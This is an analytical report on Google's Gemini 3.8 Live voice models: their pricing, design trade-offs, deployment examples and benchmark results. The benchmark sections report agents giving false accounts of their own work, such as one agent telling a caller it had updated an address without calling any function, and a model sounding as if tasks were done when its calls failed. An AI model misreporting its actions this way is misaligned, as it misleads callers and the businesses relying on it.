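Google's example compression settings start to save money on longer calls. At one turn per minute, a 30-minute call would cost about $2.30 without compression and $1.56 with it. The $2.30 figure is mostly theoretical because Google limits uncompressed audio sessions to 15 minutes.

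### The price of extended thinking

Extended Thinking costs the same per token as 3.8 Live, so any difference in the cost of a call comes from how many tokens it uses. If it generated 1,000 extra reasoning tokens in each of the ten turns, the call would cost another 4.5 cents, bringing the total to 36 cents.

Costs reported by Artificial Analysis allow an estimate of the real number. An hour of input audio costs $0.84 with 3.8 Live and $3.50 with Extended Thinking at its high setting. If the $2.66 difference all went to reasoning, it would pay for about 590,000 tokens, or roughly 4,900 for every 30 seconds of input audio. At that rate, the ten-turn call would cost 54 cents.

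That is probably too high for a shop. The test uses questions from Big Bench Audio, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives examples such as working out who is lying in a chain of five people. A question about a refund should need less reasoning. Some of the extra cost may also come from longer spoken answers and progress reports, which cost more per token than reasoning.

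Two billing rules are unclear and could raise costs. Google Cloud's definition of a turn suggests that an answer Extended Thinking gives in several parts counts as one turn, but if Google charged for the history each time the model spoke, a filler followed by an answer would roughly double the billed audio input. Developers may also pay for reasoning that produces no answer. Tech Dev Notes reports that, according to Google's general guide to thinking, Google still bills for thinking tokens when the output limit cuts off a reply. It probably also bills for reasoning lost to an interruption.

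A developer can test both cheaply by running the same recorded call at each thinking level and comparing the reported token counts with the bill.

### A thousand hours of transcription

The cost of transcription rises in proportion to the length of the audio, because there is no earlier conversation to process again. A thousand hours of audio contains 90 million audio tokens and, by Google's estimate, produces 10.5 million text tokens.

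| | Audio | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | $180 | $126 | $306 |
| Streaming | $315 | $220.50 | $535.50 |

The totals are $300 and $540 at Google's rounded prices of $0.005 and $0.009 per minute. Fast speech costs more to transcribe because it produces more text. A clinic that sends each recording twice, to get both speaker labels and correct drug names, would pay about $612.

Google charges about half as much as OpenAI for live transcription. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $0.017 a minute, or $1,020 for a thousand hours. LiveKit charges $0.0075 a minute for AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro Streaming, or $450 for a thousand hours. xAI's service is the cheapest of these. Its *Grok Voice* page lists 10 cents an hour for recordings and 20 cents for live transcription, or $100 and $200 for a thousand hours. xAI has since raised the price for voice conversations given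 on that page, so the transcription prices may also be out of date.

### The same call as a cascade

The ten-turn call is much cheaper as a cascade, in which Gemini 3.5 Transcribe converts the customer's five minutes of speech to text, Gemini 3.8 Flash generates the replies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS turns them into speech.

| Part of the call | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
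| Streaming transcription | $0.045 | $0.045 |
| Written replies | $0.010 | $0.020 |
| Speech for the replies | $0.045 | $0.091 |
| Total | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The cascade now costs about a third as much as 3.8 Live and will cost about half as much after the introductory prices end. A developer comparing the two designs in December should use the January prices.

Most of the saving comes from keeping the conversation as text. A minute of speech is 1,500 audio tokens but about 175 text tokens, and sending a text token to Gemini 3.8 Flash costs a quarter as much as sending an audio token to 3.8 Live. The program still sends the earlier conversation with each request, but this adds less than a cent over ten turns. At current prices, a conversation of 60 short turns would cost 13 cents with the cascade, compared with $1.44 with 3.8 Live without compression.

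Like the basic price for 3.8 Live, these totals exclude reasoning. They include transcription only for the time the customer is speaking. If the program streams the entire ten minutes for transcription, the cost rises by almost 3 cents.

The written replies account for so little of the total cost that a developer could afford a more capable model to write them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would add less than 2 cents to the call, not counting reasoning. But price is only one reason to choose a cascade, and a shop that needs the agent to hear irritation in a caller's voice may find the extra 22 cents worthwhile.

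### How OpenAI and xAI charge

Whether 3.8 Live is cheaper than its rivals depends on the kind of call, because the companies charge in different ways.

OpenAI's GPT-Live costs 5 cents per minute of active session, plus the cost of a separate model that does the reasoning and runs functions. The billed time includes silence and any wait for that second model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live usage and costs*. OpenAI's other system, GPT-Realtime-2.1, costs $32 per million tokens for audio input, $0.40 for cached input and $64 for audio output.

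xAI charges by the minute. eesel AI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing* (2026) reports that the model behind xAI's default voice setting changed on 5 August, which raised the price from 5 to 8 cents. LiveKit also lists 8 cents for the newer Grok Voice 3.0. Each text message that a program adds to the conversation costs another 0.4 cents, although function results are free.

The next table applies these prices to the ten-minute call.

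| Model | 10 long turns | 60 short turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.32 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live with compression at 6,000 tokens | $0.21 | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | $0.54 | $1.66 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, all history cached | $0.50 | $0.59 |
| GPT-Live-1.1, without its second model | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The row for Extended Thinking uses the estimate from the reasoning test. The row for GPT-Realtime-2.1 leaves out reasoning and assumes 600 tokens per minute of caller speech and 1,200 per minute of agent speech. These rates are consistent with the hourly prices that Artificial Analysis lists for the previous version. The GPT-Realtime-2.1 figures also depend heavily on the discount for cached input. If OpenAI charged the full input price for the history, the ten-turn call would cost about $1.78.

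Gemini 3.8 Live is the cheapest model here when turns are long. Without compression, it costs more than GPT-Live's voice fee once a ten-minute call has 19 turns, and more than Grok once it has 32. Most phone conversations have more turns than that, because people say "yes", give a number or ask a short question. With compression, these thresholds rise to 35 and 60 turns.

Google's pricing is better suited to calls with long silences. If a caller spends three minutes looking for a receipt, GPT-Live charges 15 cents. Google doesn't specify whether silence from an open microphone counts as input, but even if it does, those three minutes would cost less than 1.5 cents on that turn, though they could add the same amount to each later turn.

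### What the cost tests leave out

Artificial Analysis's figures are much more favorable to Google:

| Model | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | $3.50 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol (low) | $4.47 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $4.80 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra (medium) | $5.83 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (high) | $10.75 |

Artificial Analysis measures the cost of answering 40 spoken questions and scales it to an hour of question audio, according to *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard. The result for 3.8 Live can't include much repeated billing for conversation history. If the firm had asked all 40 questions in one session, repeated billing of the questions alone would have cost more than $5. The test therefore gives a fair price for a short exchange, such as a question about opening hours, but not for a long call.

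The figure for Grok may be too low for a different reason. It equals exactly 60 minutes at 8 cents each, so it seems to leave out the time the model spends answering.

3.8 Live did cost less in the test than Google's previous model. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) listed a cost of $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting. Token prices haven't changed since, so 3.8 Live presumably uses fewer tokens to answer the same questions.

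LiveKit also estimates that Google's models are cheaper, at 1.8 cents a minute for either September model, compared with 5 cents for GPT-Live 1 and 6.8 cents for GPT-Realtime-2.1. The ten-turn call costs 3.2 cents a minute on 3.8 Live, so LiveKit probably assumes a shorter call or counts less of the conversation history. LiveKit also gives the same estimate for both Google models, so it can't be accounting for the extra reasoning in Extended Thinking.

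3.8 Live is cheap enough for short calls, and for longer calls with few turns, to justify Google DeepMind's recommendation of it for high-volume, low-cost deployments. A call center that handles long calls with frequent turns needs compression to keep costs low, and even then a rival may be cheaper.

Extended Thinking is competitively priced for difficult questions in short calls. In Artificial Analysis's test, it costs less than GPT-Live-1 Astra and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, two models that Google compared it with on performance, according to Wheatley. In the call with ten long turns, it costs 54 cents, close to the total for GPT-Live, which costs 50 cents plus a second model. LiveKit puts the second model at about 8 cents for ten minutes with GPT-6.1 Sol. With 60 short turns, Extended Thinking is the most expensive option compared, mainly because of the repeated history rather than the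 reasoning.

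## What Google intends developers to build

Google DeepMind markets Gemini 3.8 Live for custom voice agents that handle many calls at low cost, and Extended Thinking for difficult problems with many steps. Google lists dictation, live captions and the analysis of recorded calls as uses for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It also mentions voice agents, where Transcribe would be the first stage of a cascade.

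Google Cloud lists conversational uses by industry. A shop could build a shopping assistant or a support agent, and a game studio could give its characters voices. Google also lists robots, smart glasses and vehicles. For healthcare, it suggests only guides to buildings and care logistics, which would cover booking an appointment but not assessing symptoms.

Google Cloud's suggestion for finance has become more modest. It used to propose AI advisors for wealth management and investment on its page, and now proposes agents that triage everyday banking requests. Google Cloud doesn't explain the change, but triage is a safer job for a voice agent because sending a caller to the wrong department does less harm than giving them bad investment advice.

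### Demonstrations and named customers

Google's announcement of Transcribe includes several short demonstrations. In one, the model follows a change of language during a live stream. Another shows it removing a speaker's hesitations, and a third shows a transcript with speaker labels and a timestamp for each word. The demonstrations show that the features work on the chosen examples, but they don't measure how often the features fail. The third could also mislead a developer planning live captions, because only the model for finished recordings can label speakers.

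In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, Transcribe uses the screen and chat history, with the user's permission, to get dictated file names right. The live model in the API accepts only audio, so a developer can't copy this directly. The closest substitute is to put the names of the open files in the custom vocabulary when the session starts.

Google says that Vivo, Intellitek Health and Lingopal have praised Transcribe's latency, accuracy and language support. The announcement gives no figures from them and doesn't describe what they built. Verizon and The Home Depot tested Google's previous conversation model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but that doesn't show that either uses 3.8 Live with customers.

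### What each use requires

An industry is a poor guide to choosing a model, because a single shop may need quick answers on the phone and exact records of complaints. It helps more to start from what the task requires:

| Main requirement | Example | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Checking opening hours | 3.8 Live |
| Depth of reasoning | Planning a trip around a budget and three people's dates | Extended Thinking |
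| Exact written record | Transcribing a witness interview | Transcribe, with verbatim text |
| Vision | Helping someone assemble a bicycle | 3.8 Live, or Extended Thinking for a fault that is hard to find |
| Action in other systems | Changing a booking | 3.8 Live, with BLOCKING for risky actions |

Many uses combine several of these. A programming tutor, for example, needs vision and reasoning. The model receives the student's screen as still images, in which small code may be hard to read, so the app should also send the code as text. The tutor also needs a function that runs the student's code, because otherwise it can't check whether a correction works. Extended Thinking suits this job if students will wait for help with a difficult bug.

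An agent that joins a meeting and answers only when someone says its name depends on proactive audio, the feature that lets a model leave irrelevant speech unanswered. Google now states in its best-practice guide that this feature is permanently on in both September models, so developers don't need to enable it and can't turn it off. They still have to specify in the system instruction when the agent should speak. Tests should include people talking about the agent ("Juniper got the date wrong last week") as well as to it.

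Google charges for input the whole time such an agent is listening, even if it never speaks. An hour of listening uses 90,000 tokens and costs 27 cents, not counting any repeated charges for earlier conversation. The session would also need compression to last an hour, so the agent may have lost the start of the meeting by the time someone asks about it. A detector on the device could send audio only after hearing the agent's name. This would be cheaper and more private, but the agent would miss any discussion before its name was spoken.

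Because proactive audio is always on, the model could also mistake a quiet caller on an ordinary phone line for background noise and stay silent. The program should detect speech that gets no reply and, after a few seconds, play a recorded "Sorry, could you say that again?"

### The case for a cascade

On 22 September Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, two models for the last stage of a cascade. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) describes them as Google's most expressive audio models yet. In its release notes, Google recommends Flash TTS for acting, regional dialects and long recordings, and the faster, cheaper Flash-Lite for large volumes and voice agents.

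Developers can control the accent, pacing and emotion of Flash TTS, and it can perform dialogue between two speakers, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026). *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can also create a new voice by describing it or, after a consent check, copy a real one from 30 seconds of audio. Constantin counts more than 2,000 voices, but Google's release notes mention "150+" in the API, so developers may want to check that the API offers the voice they want.

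The main advantage of a cascade is that the reply exists as text before anyone hears it. If the text model writes "Your refund has gone through" but the refund function returned an error, the program can block the sentence before it is spoken. With 3.8 Live, the program would have to hold back the audio while it checked the transcript, which would lose much of the model's speed. Checking takes time in a cascade too, since the program has to wait for the whole sentence.

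Developers can also replace each part separately. Agora, one of the platforms that connect to the Live API, shows this in a guide to using Transcribe with its voice-agent software. The guide's text describes a MiniMax voice and a text model with an OpenAI-compatible interface, but its sample code uses an older Google voice and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The code doesn't import either Google part, so it won't run as printed.

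Agora recommends measuring the delay of each stage separately, which makes it easier to find the cause when a new model slows the agent down. However, a replacement model only helps if the connecting software supports its features. For example, when Agora wrote the guide, its software kit couldn't yet turn on Transcribe's smart text.

### The case for an audio-to-audio model

An audio-to-audio model processes the caller's tone as well as the words, and tone can change what the agent should do next. If the agent asks "Shall I cancel your appointment?" and the caller answers with a long, doubtful "yes", 3.8 Live could ask again, but developers would have to test whether it does.

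It also leaves developers less to build. When a caller interrupts a cascade, the developer's software or a platform such as Agora has to stop the text model and the speech model, then work out how much of the reply the caller heard. The Live API handles part of this. A cascade also works in a language only if all three models support it, which matters for callers who switch languages.

A cascade is cheaper, but the choice should depend mainly on which mistakes would do more harm. A shop that answers questions about shoe sizes loses little if the agent words a sentence badly, and its callers will appreciate a quick, natural reply. A business that may be bound by what its agent promises has a stronger reason to use a cascade, because it can check the text before the caller hears it.

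A developer who wants 3.8 Live for most of a call can still control a few important statements. The program could generate an approved notice with Flash TTS in advance and give the model a function that plays it. The program should hold back the model's speech while the recording plays, and the function should return whether the caller heard the whole notice.

### A clinic's appointment line

3.8 Live fits this job well. Callers want a date quickly, and finding one depends more on a database search than on long reasoning. Some callers will be anxious or hard to understand, which favors a model that works from sound. Extended Thinking would add little, and it lacks the BLOCKING mode that is useful for making the booking.

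Suppose a patient asks to see Dr. Okafor next week. The agent can search for openings while the conversation continues. It offers two times, the patient chooses Tuesday at 9:20, and the agent reads back the doctor, day and time. Once the patient says yes, the model requests the booking in BLOCKING mode, so it can't announce success before the clinic's software confirms it. The software should also hold the offered times for a minute or two, so another caller can't take one while the patient checks a calendar.

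Google Cloud's *Best practices with Gemini Live API* recommends a custom vocabulary for product and medication names in a live agent's transcripts. Putting the words in the system instruction doesn't have the same effect. The clinic should test separately whether the agent also gets the names right in its spoken replies. The clinic can limit the booking function to doctors' names on its staff list, which prevents a misspelled name from reaching the calendar.

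Some patients will need slower speech, but according to Google Cloud, telling 3.8 Live to speak slowly doesn't reliably work. The alternative is to record 10 to 20 seconds of the desired voice, slow the recording without changing its pitch, and supply it as a custom voice. The model then copies the recording's pace. Because the voice is a session setting, the clinic would have to choose a pace before the call or resume the session with a slower voice.

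The agent shouldn't decide whether a symptom is urgent. If a patient mentions chest pain while choosing a time, it should stop the booking and follow the clinic's emergency procedure. If a patient asks about medicine, it can take a message, and the clinic can send the recording to gemini-3.5-transcribe with a list of drug names. Staff should receive the verbatim text and the audio so they can check a dose before acting on it.

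### A bank dispute

A customer calls about a $240 payment to a company they don't recognize. Blocking the card is most urgent, and a mistaken block is inconvenient but usually easy to reverse. The dispute needs more care, because the outcome may depend on the customer's exact words and the bank can't easily take back a promise.

A cascade is the better choice here. The first stage should be gemini-3.5-transcribe-live in verbatim mode, so that the record keeps any corrections the customer makes. The text model then identifies the type of dispute and drafts a reply, which the program checks before Flash-Lite TTS reads it aloud.

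For example, the text model might write, "I've opened a dispute, and you'll have your $240 back by Friday." The program can check whether the dispute function returned a case number. If it didn't, the first half of the sentence is false. The program can also reject any promise of a refund that the bank hasn't approved, and substitute "I can open a dispute for you now, and a colleague will review it." These checks won't catch every misleading sentence, so the bank should use fixed wording for any notice the law requires.

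The rules on disputes can be complicated, so extra reasoning time may help. In a cascade, the bank can give the text model that time and play an approved phrase such as "I'm checking the rules for this payment" while the customer waits. Extended Thinking is less suitable because it gives spoken progress reports while it reasons, and the bank could not check them without delaying them.

The cascade also simplifies record-keeping. The program already has the agent's exact words and the customer's transcript as separate texts, so it doesn't need diarization to tell them apart. The bank should still keep the audio where the law allows.

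The main loss is the customer's tone of voice. A customer following a scammer's instructions may sound frightened while saying ordinary words, and the text model won't detect the fear. This is a good reason to offer a member of staff early in the call, and a person should decide the claim in any case. Google Cloud suggests using agents in banking for triage, which is a much more limited role than deciding claims.

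### Captions for a public meeting

Captions need no agent, so the right model is gemini-3.5-transcribe-live, with the names of council members, local streets and projects in the custom vocabulary. Verbatim mode is better here than smart mode, whose edits could confuse the audience.

A two-hour meeting takes at least twelve overlapping sessions, so the captioning program has to remove the repeated words. It can show interim text in a lighter color and darken it when the final version arrives, so readers know which words may still change.

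Google's live transcription doesn't label speakers. If the sound system provides a separate channel for each council member's microphone, though, the program can transcribe each channel in its own session and show the member's name. Sending sound only from microphones in use would limit the cost. Members of the public may share one microphone, so a clerk could enter their names as they come forward.

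At the error rate reported for streaming, an hour of captions would contain about 360 errors. Most may be harmless, but some could reverse the meaning, since "we can approve this" and "we can't approve this" sound almost the same. Someone should watch the captions during the meeting to correct serious errors and notice if the text stops. If some people depend on the captions to take part, the council should have a human captioner ready to take over.

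To prepare the official minutes, the council can send the recording to gemini-3.5-transcribe after the meeting. Transcribing it with speaker labels takes four requests on the Gemini API or eight on Google Cloud. A clerk then has to match the labels across the parts of the recording, add the names and check the votes against the audio.

### Writing the instructions

Google recommends that the system instruction describe the agent's persona first, then the rules of the conversation, then guardrails. The rules should separate steps that happen once from topics the caller can return to. A clinic's agent might ask for a name and date of birth once, then let the patient move freely between bookings, directions and opening hours.

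Each function call should have its own sentence, such as "Then invoke find_patient with these details." For guardrails, Google suggests giving specific cases and the response to each. If the model still isn't precise enough, developers can add the word "unmistakably". The model waits for input before it speaks, so if the agent is to start the conversation, the program has to send a prompt asking for a greeting.

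Google's example is a career coach named Laura, and parts of it would be a mistake to copy. The instruction forbids her to repeat what clients say, which keeps the conversation lively but would stop a clinic's agent from reading back a date of birth. It also tells her to draw on an invented background in Brooklyn, which could lead a caller to think Laura is human.

According to Google, the model performs best on tasks that need a single function call. A clinic would therefore do better with one function that finds a doctor's openings than with separate functions to find the doctor's ID and search the calendar. Google also prefers short prompts to multi-page instructions and recommends a separate system instruction for each agent.

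For longer procedures, Google Cloud suggests prompt chaining, which gives the model one step at a time. In its example, the model calls a function named get_next_prompt after each task to get the next instruction. This lets the program withhold the booking step until the patient passes an identity check. The sample function restarts from the first step if the program calls it afresh each time, so the program has to keep track of the current step.

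### When to confirm and when to hand over

The career coach's functions include a rule that the model may book an appointment only after it has presented the openings and the client has explicitly confirmed a date and time. The model could still call the booking function too early, so the developer's code should check important actions itself.

The amount of confirmation needed depends on how hard the action is to undo. Looking up an opening needs none, and asking would annoy the caller. For a booking, the program should read the details back once. For a large payment, it could ask the caller to press a key or approve the amount in the bank's app, which avoids relying on the model's interpretation of a spoken "yes". Delay in blocking a stolen card can cost money, so one clear request should be enough once the caller has passed the bank's identity check.

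A lost connection can also affect confirmation. If a caller says "no, stop" while the program is reconnecting, those words may never reach the model. On the Agent Platform, the program can number its messages, keep copies, and resend any that the server hasn't processed. It should delay any action that is hard to undo until it has resent them.

Google's best-practice guides don't cover transferring a call to a person. The sample design that Google Cloud built with LiveKit passes callers from one AI agent to another. For callers who need a human decision, developers have to add their own transfer function and connect it to their phone system.

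The agent should always transfer a caller who asks for a person, without trying to talk them out of it. It should also always transfer the call in an emergency, after a failed identity check, or when the caller complains about the agent's own mistake. The developer's code can cover some cases that the model may miss, for instance by starting a transfer after two failed lookups. The code should also be able to transfer the call when the Live API session has failed and the model is unavailable.

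The staff member needs a short account of the call that covers who the caller is, what they want, which actions have succeeded and what the agent has promised. The program should take the list of completed actions from its own log, since the model's summary may describe a refund that never went through. If nobody is available, the agent can offer a call back, but only at a time the staff schedule allows.

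## How the live models perform in tests

Google cited six test results when it released the two Live models, and Wheatley reported them the same day. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 82.6 on an index that combines several tests, 97.7 percent on spoken reasoning questions, 68.6 percent on customer-service calls and 35.1 percent on banking calls. The default model, Gemini 3.8 Live, came second in a contest in which people vote and first on EVA-Bench, a test from the software company ServiceNow.

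Most of these figures come from outside Google. Artificial Analysis publishes the same index, reasoning and customer-service scores on its own leaderboard. The banking score probably comes from Artificial Analysis too, because its version of that test has 97 tasks, and 34 out of 97 is 35.1 percent. The EVA-Bench result is harder to trace because anyone can run the test, which ServiceNow maintains, and Wheatley gives the rank without a score. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google had Artificial Analysis and Scale AI run two of the tests and ran a third, on function calling, itself.

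The table shows where the models stood in late November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis.

| Rank | Model | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Arena rating | Task success | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phonic 1.1 (high) | 89.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 1053 | 92.9% | 0.80 s |
| 3 | Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1053 | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| 4 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1013 | 87.4% | 1.34 s |
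| 5 | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 960 | 89.1% | 1.35 s |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 1083 | 93.2% | 1.18 s |
| 11 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 72.0 | 96.6% | 37.7% | 1063 | 71.8% | 2.99 s |
| 18 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 64.2 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 1092 | 74.6% | 0.96 s |

Extended Thinking led the index only briefly. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) put GPT-Live-1 Astra just behind it at launch, with 81.5. Astra, Grok Voice 3.0 and two models from Phonic have since passed it. Blake also gives both Google models 82.6, but the default model's score is eight points lower.

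### What goes into the index

The Speech to Speech Index, which Wheatley calls the Quality Index, is the average of four scores: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, task success and an arena score based on people's votes. All of Extended Thinking's lead over 3.8 Live comes from τ-Voice, where a 38.5-point difference adds 9.6 points to the index. Extended Thinking gains another 1.5 points from Big Bench Audio and loses about 3 on task success and the arena score, which both involve people.

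The arena rating is an Elo rating, which rises when people prefer a model to its opponent and falls when they don't. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score out of 100:

Arena score = 100 ÷ (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) ÷ 400))

In its index, the firm uses the rating a model had when it first qualified for publication, and doesn't update it. Extended Thinking's index score implies a rating of about 990 at that point. With its current rating of 960, the model's index score would be 81.7.

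The firm changed the index twice in August, so earlier scores aren't comparable with these. It first added the arena, then replaced a test of turn-taking with one of task success. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first in June with 77.2, now scores 73.6.

### Reasoning about a spoken question

In Big Bench Audio, the model receives one recorded question and gives one spoken answer, with no simulated caller. A judge model then compares that answer with the official one. The 1,000 questions are spoken in 23 synthetic voices. They are divided equally among four types: logical arguments, directions, counting, and working out who is telling the truth. In one question, a person walks ten steps, turns around, walks four and then six more, and turns around again. The model has to determine whether the person is back at the start, which they are.

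Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score almost 40 percent. Several models get nearly everything right, so the test does little to show which of them is better. It does distinguish Google's two models, since Extended Thinking missed 23 questions and 3.8 Live missed 83.

The default model is a large improvement on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting. It scores five points lower than the older model does at its high setting but starts speaking 1.8 seconds sooner.

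### Complete customer-service calls

τ-Voice tests whether an agent can finish a job over the phone. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, built it at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A language model plays the caller and writes each line, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The agent has a policy to follow and functions for looking up and changing records.

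Of the 278 tasks, 114 are in retail, 114 are in telecoms and 50 are for an airline. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up in the one correct state and, where it matters, the agent has told the caller the right things. If a customer wants to exchange a puzzle and correct an address, an agent that only exchanges the puzzle gets no credit.

In Artificial Analysis's version, GPT-4.1 plays the caller in seven voices, five of them with varied accents and backgrounds. Extended Thinking completes 68.6 percent of tasks and 3.8 Live completes 30.1 percent, which is less than 3.1 Flash Live completes at its high setting. A team that relies on that setting for complicated requests may therefore get worse results from 3.8 Live, and should test Extended Thinking as well.

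Speech makes these tasks much harder. Sierra's text test uses the same tasks, functions and policies, so the scores are directly comparable. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks in text, while a Gemini 2.5 Live model completed 31 percent with clear audio and 26 percent with noise, accents and interruptions.

Ray and colleagues also had two people examine 91 failed calls. The most common obstacle was the identity check, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Other agents missed the second half of a request. One told the caller it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any function.

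Artificial Analysis has since introduced τ-Voice 2.0, which has 150 tasks and uses GPT-5.5 as the caller. The firm warns against comparing scores across versions. The figures in the table appear to be from the first version, because GPT-Realtime-2's score of 39.8 percent hasn't changed since June. In version 2.0, GPT-Live gets extra instructions and a different caller setup, which makes its results harder to compare with those of Google's models.

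### From 97.7 percent to 35.1 percent

The banking test uses tasks from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The agent works for an invented bank whose rules aren't in its instructions. While the caller waits, the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents, using keyword search, search by meaning, or simple commands for reading files. GPT-5.5 again plays the caller, and a call can last 40 minutes. Success depends on the final state of the database in 88 of the 97 tasks, and on the agent's actions in the other nine.

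In an invented task of this kind, a customer wants the bank to refund a $40 late fee. The general policy allows such refunds, but a separate document limits this customer's type of card to one refund a year, of at most $25.

| Step | What the agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm who is calling | Mishears a letter, so the identity check fails |
| 2 | Find the rules | Finds the general policy and misses the limit for this card |
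| 3 | Look up the card and past refunds | Accepts the caller's word that there were none |
| 4 | Work out the amount | Promises the full $40 |
| 5 | Explain the limit and get a "yes" | Takes "okay, I see" as consent |
| 6 | Refund $25, once | Announces the refund without calling the function |

A Big Bench Audio question resembles the fourth step in isolation, because it contains all the facts the model needs and the answer doesn't depend on earlier steps. In the banking task, a model that calculates perfectly will still refund $40 if its search missed the second document. Only the first step depends mainly on speech recognition, so improving that alone wouldn't fix the rest.

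Small error rates also add up over several steps. An agent that got each of the six steps right 84 percent of the time would complete only 35 percent of such tasks, if an error at one step didn't make errors at other steps more likely.

The 35.1 percent figure is rough because Artificial Analysis allows one attempt per task. The formula the firm uses for its task success intervals would give a range of 26 to 45 percent. Its main table has no banking column, so it doesn't show how 3.8 Live or its rivals compare on banking tasks. Based on the τ-Voice results, 3.8 Live would probably do worse than Extended Thinking.

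### Which models people prefer

The Speech Agent Arena uses human callers. Artificial Analysis pays screened participants to carry out the same task with two unnamed models and then choose the one they preferred. In 20 of the 35 scenarios, the caller only needs information, such as a pool's Sunday opening hours. In the other 15, the model has to do something, such as order two pizzas and a side for under $45.

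3.8 Live is still second among the models on the main leaderboard, nine points behind its predecessor, 3.1 Flash Live at the minimal setting. That gap is too small to matter, since Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave most models margins of error of nearly 30 points either way in September. Ratings also change as votes come in. Between two snapshots Artificial Analysis took a few days apart in November, 3.8 Live gained nine points and GPT-Live-1 Astra lost 14.

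The 123-point gap between Google's two new models is more meaningful. It implies that people would prefer 3.8 Live to Extended Thinking in about two out of three comparisons. Artificial Analysis found in August that people tended to prefer models that responded quickly and sounded natural. Extended Thinking starts speaking only 0.17 seconds later than 3.8 Live, so if speed explains the preference, callers may dislike waiting for the answer after the filler phrase. The published votes don't show whether this is the cause.

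3.1 Flash Live was the most popular model in August even though it failed a quarter of the tasks that required an action. According to Artificial Analysis, the model sometimes sounded as if it had done the task when the function call had gone wrong. 3.8 Live is about as popular and completes 93.2 percent of these tasks. Its higher completion rate is the best evidence that the new default model is an improvement for ordinary calls.

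The same model scores lower on τ-Voice, completing 30.1 percent of tasks, because the arena's tasks are simpler and its grading is more forgiving. A typical arena task is to book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time is taken. The graders look only at the final function call, so a failed lookup doesn't count against the model if the booking is right. They also accept any plausible spelling of a name the caller didn't spell out. In τ-Voice, a misspelled name could prevent the model from getting past the identity check.

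*EVA-Bench* (2026), from ServiceNow's research group, describes a test with 213 scenarios in three business settings. In each scenario, one program, the simulated caller, phones another. The test checks each conversation for mistakes by the caller and repeats any call that the caller spoiled. It then scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately. None of the 12 systems in the May paper scored above 0.5 on both.

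The paper also compares how often a system succeeds at least once in several attempts with how often it succeeds every time. For the median system, the gap between the two on accuracy was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system can rank first on EVA-Bench and still fail often. Wheatley's report doesn't specify which score put 3.8 Live first, or where Extended Thinking ranked.

### A billing line with the television on

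In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 3.8 Live on calls to an electricity company. They work for Veris AI, which built the test. Each of the 100 tasks contains two to four requests, such as asking whether paperless billing is on and then turning it on. The agent has to verify the caller, make exactly the right changes in the right order, and state the required facts. Another language model checks this against the transcript and the record of function calls.

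| Model | Completed calls | 95% interval | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 44.7% | 38.8–50.7% | 2.64 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 40.1% | 34.6–45.9% | 1.66 s |
| GPT-Live 1 | 39.2% | 33.5–45.3% | 1.62 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 25.6% | 20.9–31.0% | 2.66 s |

The improvement over 3.1 is clear, but the intervals for the top three overlap too much to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live played the caller in the test, and it sometimes skipped a request or hung up early. The researchers discarded 402 of the 4,200 calls, mostly because of these errors.

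Across all 14 systems, agents completed 56 percent of calls with two requests and 24 percent of calls with four. The tasks also differed, so the extra requests may not explain the whole drop. One cause was that when the next request came up, agents forgot an action the caller had already confirmed.

Background sound had a larger effect. Agents completed 39 percent of calls in a quiet room, 41 percent with street noise, 27 percent with café chatter and 9 percent with a television on. Some agents answered the broadcast, and others cancelled their own replies because of it. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5 percent of the television calls. Grok and GPT-Live coped best with the television, despite Google DeepMind's claims about background chatter. A shop whose customers phone from home should run the television test first.

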